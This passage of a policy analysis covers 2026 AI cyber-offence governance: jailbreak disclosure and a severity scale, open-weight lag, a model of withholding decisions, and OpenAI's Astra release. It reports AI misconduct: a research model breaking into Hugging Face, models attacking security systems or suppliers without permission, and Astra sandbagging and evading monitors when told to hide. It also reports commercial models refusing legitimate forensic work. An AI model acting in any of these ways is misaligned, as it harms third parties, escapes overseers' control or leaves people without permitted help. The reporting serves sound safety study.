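Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies, and their foreign employees, to use it. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. Axios said it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns about the jailbreak.

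Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to detect and block risky requests. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged at the time that it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users within days of the relaunch. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the classifier did little to make attacks harder and made some honest work more difficult. Those extra blocks would be easier to justify if the government had shown that the technique could do more.

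The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have published no report on them, so readers do not know how many attempts its testers made, what they were trying to get the model to do, or how often they succeeded. CAISI did publish a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that describes the benchmarks and the test set-up.

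A fuller report on Fable 5 would have been especially useful because CAISI's reported verdict is hard to reconcile with the order. Kessler told Congress that the department had acted on its own "evaluation of the risks", and when a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI rated even the old safeguards very highly. CAISI may have changed its view after further testing, or the evaluation behind the order may have been about something else, such as the partners, but outsiders can't tell without dates and results.

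*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's final letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

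These commitments should give the government better information next time, but neither side published a level of risk that would trigger another order. The order also affected other companies. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

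In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, warned against assuming that the company will be right next time. A developer may dismiss a jailbreak that is dangerous, and a government with no agreed way to measure severity would then have trouble showing that that case differed from this one.

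### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent in June. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

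A scorer rates the jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
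- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill in prompting a person needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero.

The scorer adds up the results to get a provisional level. The final level can't be lower than this, but it can be higher, for example if the jailbreak has produced a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick remedy. If capability gain is zero, the scorer skips the other three scores and rates the finding CJS-0.

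Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a public model identify a subtle kind of flaw in programs that open image files. No available tool can find such flaws. The technique works on several programs but has no other use, and even a skilled user needs dozens of attempts. The researcher reports it privately. Its capability gain is high, its breadth and ease of weaponization are low, and its discoverability is zero.

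If somebody then posts the technique online, discoverability rises to the maximum, which raises the total. If a free scanner can later find the same flaws, capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, even though anyone can now use it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

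Amazon's finding would also score zero based on Anthropic's test results. An official who believed that the technique opened up the model's full abilities would score it high on capability gain and breadth. The scale could not have settled that disagreement, but both sides could have seen from it that they needed to test whether weaker models could match the output and whether the technique worked on other tasks.

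However, the zero rule might give a zero to a technique that could uncover new flaws, if the scorer looks only at a demonstration on old ones. Researchers often demonstrate jailbreaks on old flaws because these are safe to discuss and easy to verify, and Anthropic says the flaws in Amazon's report were already known. A better test would give the jailbroken model and several public models the same unfamiliar code, with the same budget, and compare what they find. The draft's wording allows such a test, since it concerns how far the technique takes an attacker, but a developer short of time could skip it.

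### Who should set the scale and apply it

Anthropic had good reasons to write a first draft. It knows its safeguards in detail, it receives reports of jailbreaks, and it had just lost two products because there was no agreed measure. Publishing the criteria also lets researchers criticise a score by saying which of the four parts is wrong. The rule against lowering a score removes one obvious way to play down a bad result.

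But a developer benefits from low scores, which let it keep selling the model and put off costly repairs. Under the zero rule, the argument Anthropic used in its own defence in June becomes decisive. A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' abilities is harmless in this respect, so this doesn't make the rule wrong. However, the choice of comparison tools matters a great deal, and the draft would let the developer make it.

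Outside testers already complain about this kind of control. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix them. This account draws on experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. Testers have an interest in gaining influence, but the complaint is plausible, and a scale that the developer both writes and applies would not address it.

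The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. Their criteria would overlap with Anthropic's but would also cover whether the jailbreak keeps working through the long autonomous tasks that an intrusion would require.

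Having the government reproduce the finding would fix the main problem in June, when each side relied on tests the other had not accepted. But the government would not be a neutral scorer. The Pentagon had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A government score would deserve trust only if the scorers published enough of their evidence for others to dispute it.

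The draft led to further work, or at least anticipated it. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. With a shared system, one company could not easily change the criteria after an embarrassing finding. But the Forum's members would still be writing the scale for their own models, so there is still a case for having someone else check the scores.

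## Open-weight models: whom does withholding delay?

When one developer withholds a model, others can still publish theirs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release with open weights. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 became available again, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it published the weights eleven days later. The effect of withholding therefore depends on how good open-weight models are at attacking software, how soon they appear, and who can get a substitute before then.

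### How far open models trail

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, before the model's weights were released. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at this work, but much worse than the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, which reflects partial progress. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

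On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

K3 was therefore a substitute for only some purposes. An attacker who already had access to a small, poorly defended network could hope to take it over with K3 after several attempts, but one who wanted a new browser exploit would still have gained a great deal from a model like Mythos Preview.

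The assessment compared K3 with closed models whose safeguards the testers had switched off. That is the right way to compare capabilities, but ordinary customers get the closed models with safeguards on. For tasks those safeguards block, K3 may have been more useful to a criminal despite being less capable. K3's overall rating was also less certain than the other models' ratings because it came from ExploitBench alone.

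The joint assessment did not express the gap in months, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, did so for two earlier models. It found closed models with similar scores and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It was less confident in the network comparison because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and it thought it had slightly underestimated the open models by not tuning its set-up for them. Epoch AI's separate index of security benchmarks gives a similar result. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds GLM-5.3, a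 later model from the same company, comparable to the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not show whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gave a reason to doubt that they would. K3 could solve some long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were still clearly more reliable. K3 seemed to lag less in security knowledge than in keeping a long operation on course after setbacks.

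An open-weight model caught up with Claude Mythos 5, from June, on simulated attacks later in the year. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models were about equally good on new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

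On this kind of task, Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted users in June, had an open-weight equivalent in K3.1 Pro about five months later, slightly sooner than Anthropic had expected. However, ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders. The comparison also doesn't show that K3.1 Pro writes browser exploits as well as Mythos 5 does.

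The best closed models had improved in the meantime, and AISI wrote that its results suggested the gap had broadly held. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do that. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

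### Who would have waited longest

The gap between release dates is an average for the whole world, and some groups can wait much less or much longer. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights months before an equivalent open model exists, and a small hospital might be unable to run the open model even after its release. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for K3, so many people who can download it can't run it on their own equipment.

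Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of these unequal waits. A developer has finished an AI model that helps both attackers and defenders, and it has four options:

- It can keep the model under its own control, as a hosted service or for approved users only.
- It can give selected defenders a head start and publish the weights later.
- It can publish the weights at once with safeguards.
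- It can publish them at once with almost no restrictions.

Commey distinguishes three groups: skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and ordinary defenders, the many independent maintainers and organisations that look after software and networks.

If the developer restricts the model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. The yearly rate is λS for skilled attackers and λD for defenders. Commey assumes these rates are constant, so a group that has already waited a year is no more likely to find a substitute next week than one that has just started looking. For a group with rate λ, the average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

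If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add up. If theft had a rate of 0.3 a year and a rival's release had a rate of 0.65, the combined rate would be 0.95. Another route is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's results. A company can distil only a model it can query, so withholding a model may also slow the arrival of some substitutes.

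Releasing the weights gives everyone the model immediately, but at any later time it adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then anyway. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, and the group would otherwise obtain a substitute at rate λ, release adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to the group's capability at time t after release. For the same q, release therefore adds most to the groups that would have waited longest.

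In Commey's baseline, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so skilled attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute without any release. Release would add 0.39q to the attackers' share and 0.50q to the defenders' share. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

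| Time after the decision | Added for skilled attackers | Added for ordinary defenders | Added for opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79q | 0.84q | nearly q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | nearly q |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q | nearly q |

The result for skilled attackers and defenders is based on the assumption that the model is equally useful to both. At the baseline rates, release would add more for skilled attackers after one year if the model were at least 29% more useful to them than to defenders. In Commey's full baseline, the model is about 16% more useful to skilled attackers, so release still adds slightly more for defenders (0.47, compared with 0.43 for skilled attackers). Release can also add more for skilled attackers if defenders find substitutes faster than they do. With substitution rates of 0.2 for skilled attackers (λS) and 1.5 for defenders (λD), release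 adds about 3.7 times as much for skilled attackers as for defenders after a year.

Commey assumes that opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly all of q. In this analysis, withholding delays them the most. That is a good argument for withholding. People who say that attackers will get the capability anyway tend to overlook it because they usually have states and large criminal groups in mind.

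But the assumption holds only until someone else publishes the weights of an equivalent model. When someone does, as Moonshot did in November, opportunistic attackers who can pay to run the model gain a substitute on the same day as everyone else. Commey acknowledges that the mathematics leaves out such shared events. These releases shorten the delay for opportunistic attackers to roughly the four to seven months that AISI measured, and they also limit how long skilled attackers can be ahead of defenders. If an open equivalent always appears after five months and the baseline rates describe only the other routes to a substitute, about 33% of skilled attackers and 25% of defenders would have found one on their own by then.

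### Whether a head start is long enough

A defender-first window, such as Project Glasswing, protects people only if the selected defenders finish their repairs before skilled attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it. Commey gives defenders a deployment rate μ, so they need 1/μ years on average to put protection in place. The window lasts τ years.

Defenders may finish at any moment within the window. For each moment, Commey multiplies the probability that they finish then by the probability that attackers still have no substitute. Adding up these products over the whole window gives the chance that defenders come first:

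μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

If repairs take three months on average (a μ of 4) and the window is six months, the chance is about 0.74 at the baseline λS of 0.95. It falls to about 0.49 if λS rises to 4. These inputs are also illustrative, and a μ of 4 is at the top of the main range that Commey tests.

| Average time to deploy protection | Skilled attackers' average wait | Length of window | Chance that defenders come first |
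|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 1.05 years (λS = 0.95) | 6 months | 0.74 |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 1.05 years | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 3 months | 3 months (λS = 4) | 6 months | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 months | 0.50 |
| 1.5 months (μ = 8) | 3 months | 6 months | 0.67 |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months | 12 months | 0.11 |

When attackers find substitutes quickly, a longer window barely helps. Doubling it from six months to a year raises the chance from 0.49 to 0.50, while doubling the speed of repairs raises it to 0.67. A developer that wants its head start to work should therefore fund repairs before considering a longer restriction. The open-source projects that received Project Glasswing's reports made repairs much more slowly than in most of these examples. Even a generous reading of Anthropic's patch counts implies a μ of only about 1.1, which gives a chance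 of 0.34 with the baseline λS and a six-month window.

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to speed up repairs. It checks AI-assisted reports of flaws, ranks them and passes them to the people who can act on them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times, so outsiders can't tell whether the clearinghouse has raised μ.

In 2008 Arora, Telang and Xu worked out how long someone who finds a software security flaw should wait before disclosing it, given that the vendor needs time to write a patch. Commey says the defender-first window poses a problem with the same structure. An attacker who finds a substitute for the model corresponds to one who rediscovers the flaw, and the selected defenders' work corresponds to the vendor's patch.

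The comparison leaves out the pressure that disclosure deadlines put on vendors to finish sooner. In Commey's formula, μ stays the same however long the window is. If defenders work faster when they know a release is coming, a short window with a fixed end may do better than the formula suggests. A window without an end date, like the one Anthropic announced in April, would not have that advantage.

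### Why no policy always wins

Whether to release a model depends on more than who gains most from doing so. Commey also compares the benefits of each policy, such as privacy and local control, with the harm from misuse. Releasing open weights adds a one-off harm because nobody can recall them, and harm grows faster than attackers' lead over defenders.

With the baseline inputs, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years followed by open weights with safeguards. It scores −1.07, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards immediately, which scores −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and nearly unrestricted weights score −1.96. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as advice, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows.

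Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, and many independent defenders who make good use of the model |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | More misuse, but broad access still helps defenders enough to justify an eventual release |
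| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and skilled attackers who are slow to find substitutes |
| Open weights with almost no restrictions | 6.8% | So little misuse that safeguards mainly get in the way of honest users |

These shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rises to 32.3% with wider ranges and falls to 7.7% with narrower ones. The variation within the results is more informative, and it is greater for opportunistic misuse than for the speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes. Controlled access wins in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It wins in 12.9% of the cases where skilled attackers find substitutes fastest and 25.3% of those where they are slowest. Anyone arguing for or against withholding a model therefore needs an estimate of opportunistic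 misuse at least as much as an estimate of how quickly a hostile state could catch up.

The most successful policy in the table also depends on better safeguards than the leading open models seem to have. Commey assumes that safeguards on open weights deter 30% to 85% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. This is plausible in principle, since a casual user may give up after a refusal. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. For offensive-security work, both releases look more like the policy that wins in 6.8% of cases than the one that wins in 43.6%.

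The analysis makes several other simplifications that matter for real decisions. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although K3 was good enough for some attacks and not for others. It assumes that every repair works and that no selected defender leaks the model during the head start, but outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. It also counts both a model that fifty organisations can use and a service that anyone can buy as controlled access, though they reach very different numbers of defenders and opportunistic attackers.

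Commey also stresses that AISI's measurements do not provide the missing rates. The time between two release dates differs from the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute, and both differ from the time a defender needs to install a tested patch. The analysis is most useful for identifying what a developer would have to estimate before claiming that a restriction gives defenders more time.

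### What defenders gain from open weights

The clearest recent example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model running in an internal security test with reduced safeguards broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, Hugging Face's staff first tried commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

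For this task, a capable model that refused was no more useful than one its developer had withheld. Commey points out that Hugging Face did not name the commercial providers and that nobody tested the models side by side, so the case can't show how often such refusals happen or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted services and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that hosted models reject.

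Open weights also protect users from losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends them as one hedge for countries without a leading AI developer, after the June export order cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning. It adds that this hedge carries political risk, because many of the best open models come from Chinese companies. A country that relies on them can keep the copies it has, but it depends on another government's decisions about future releases.

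AISI estimated that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help both a volunteer maintainer who wants to check a project's code and a criminal who wants to try hundreds of targets.

The main argument against open weights is that a mistake is permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copies or rely on the licence to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. They also warn that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further.

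This argument is strongest for a model that is better at attacks than every earlier open model, since releasing a weaker one adds little risk even if the release is permanent. Defenders can do much of their work with models that are several months old, as Hugging Face did, so they can still benefit from open weights if developers keep the newest and most capable models closed for a while.

Commercial interests can distort decisions toward either withholding or releasing a model. Commey notes that a company with a closed model earns money from restricting access, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights may do so to attract users or undercut a competitor, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that how openly a developer releases a model should depend on demonstrated safety. That requires developers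 to publish their assessments, but in 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for doing so. Meta had just released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

### Apertus 1.5: an open release with published reasons

Apertus 1.5 shows what such an assessment can look like for a less capable model. It comes from a Swiss public project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The project published versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training data and code.

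The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) includes a one-sentence threat model for offensive security, in which a malicious party uses the model to design, support and conceal attacks. Before the release, the project gave the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland early access to test for this. The company found the models of limited use to attackers and significantly less useful than other common open-weight models. It also found that they did not follow output formats reliably enough to automate attacks. The project's safety team decided that these results were no reason to block the release.

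The project was right to make versions of its models that don't refuse requests and to give outside evaluators access to them. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a test that counts refusals would reveal little about the model's risk. Xu and colleagues state that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited ability.

The project withheld the criteria for its manual tests because these could help malicious users, but it offers the review report on request. Readers can't check the short published summary of the security test because it gives no scores, number of attempts or budget, and doesn't name the models that Orange Cyberdefense used for comparison. The threat model doesn't distinguish beginners from skilled criminals, although release affects the two very differently in Commey's analysis. Still, readers learn what the project was worried about, who tested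 for it and why the project went ahead.

The stated reason for this release would not justify releasing a stronger model. It depends partly on a comparison with other open models, which becomes easier to pass each time somebody publishes a more capable one. It also depends on weaknesses that further training might fix. Other people can now train Apertus to follow output formats more reliably, and Xu and colleagues list combining tool use with step-by-step reasoning among the first targets for their next version. If they succeed, that version will need a new security test, because the limits that made this release acceptable may no longer apply.

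## Releasing high-risk models with safeguards and vetted access

The Apertus project could publish its weights because its models were poor at attacking software. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models they considered dangerous but wanted to sell. Both companies kept the weights private, sold the public a version with safeguards against offensive-security work, and gave vetted security professionals a version with fewer blocks. This gives ordinary customers most of the model's capabilities and approved defenders the rest. Attackers can also get the restricted capabilities if the safeguards fail or they pass the vetting.

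### Rules that tie capability to release

OpenAI decides on releases under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The framework grades how dangerous a model's abilities are, and the grades that matter for security are High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI may release such a model once it judges that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Its first release of a model that it treated as High was in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

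A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. A Critical model needs strong safeguards during development as well as before release, because someone could steal it, or it could take harmful actions itself, before any customer has used it.

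Under the April 2025 version, a group of senior OpenAI staff recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The Critical threshold that OpenAI quoted in August 2026 has essentially the same wording as in April 2025, so the company does not seem to have changed the threshold before releasing a model that crossed it. The weaker part of the rule is the word "sufficiently", which OpenAI does not quantify and interprets for its own product.

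Anthropic has relied less on a written threshold than OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview in April. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but it did not tie that threshold to a particular score or task. Outsiders can therefore judge whether Anthropic's decision was sensible, but they can't check it against a written rule as they can with OpenAI's.

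### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for work on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Approved security customers used Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers.

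Anthropic published several results on these safeguards. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. Outside researchers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. An external partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, AISI's testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

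Amazon reported the bypass that led to the June suspension just two days after launch. A search for universal jailbreaks can easily miss a technique that works on only one kind of request, so "no universal jailbreak" is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This aim is realistic, and it explains why Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. To judge whether the safeguards achieve it, readers would need to know how long a skilled attacker takes to break through and how quickly Anthropic notices. The hours of unsuccessful testing give some evidence of the effort required, but the launch announcement included no detection times.

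Anthropic kept the same arrangement in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another pair of models that share one underlying model, available at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is about a third of what Mythos Preview cost partners in April, so an approved defender can now search much more code for the same money.

### Astra's 27 days from warning to release

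OpenAI's decision was harder to defend because it had put its model in the highest category of its own framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra.

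Strong evidence supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. Astra found and used two zero-days while working on that test. In expert-led assessments, it also turned previously unknown flaws into working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

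*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reaches a slightly different conclusion. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws, but that this ability "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both results can be right, since the testers attacked different systems. But the disagreement shows that whether a model meets the Critical threshold depends heavily on what the tester counts as hardened.

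OpenAI argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to justify releasing Astra. By default, Astra should refuse the kind of work that led to its Critical rating, so if the safeguards work, the public can use the model without access to those abilities. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

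### The December network test

On 1 December, AISI published the results of a test that shows what those abilities allow models to do without safeguards. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

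| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all twelve less than about 5% of the time.

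AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The set-up closely matches the rating's condition about new attacks on hardened targets, since the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools without human help. However, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The routing mistake matters most because it removed a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to include, so the success rate on the network as designed could be lower.

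The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice something. Irregular's tests offer some support for the idea that a team might detect such an attack. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored about the same on evading detection (52% against 51%). As with The Last Ones, the result on this network is weaker evidence about organisations with a staffed security team.

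AISI also switched the safeguards off, so the results describe what an attacker could do after stealing the model, defeating its safeguards or getting approved access under false pretences. Each run cost $168, which almost any attacker could afford. The test does not show whether the public release was safe, because that depends on the safeguards, which it did not measure.

### How much is public about Astra's safeguards

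OpenAI's clearest figure is the model's own refusal rate. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would get through at least once about 83% of the time.

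That calculation exaggerates the danger in practice. When one attempt fails, similar attempts tend to fail too, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers and a stricter refusal policy for accounts that it considers high-risk. An intrusion also requires many requests, any of which could trigger an alarm. Readers would need to know the success rate of a determined attacker against all the layers at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions internal and external jailbreak testing but doesn't give that rate. The public evidence on what Astra can do without safeguards is much better than the evidence on how well the safeguards work.

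OpenAI also had to guard against harmful actions by the model itself, after one of its research models broke into Hugging Face in July. It built a test in which a model facing very hard or impossible tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later in September, AISI found that Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests put the model in different situations, so its good behaviour in OpenAI's test poorly predicted its behaviour in AISI's.

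Monitoring is meant to catch harmful behavior that training fails to prevent, but OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, which weaken its case for releasing the model.

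### Who gets the less restricted version

Anthropic reorganised its vetted access in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include its most capable models, such as Mythos. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives more detail. Defense Access covers work such as monitoring, incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply for it. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and simulated attacks and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is the highest tier. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements.

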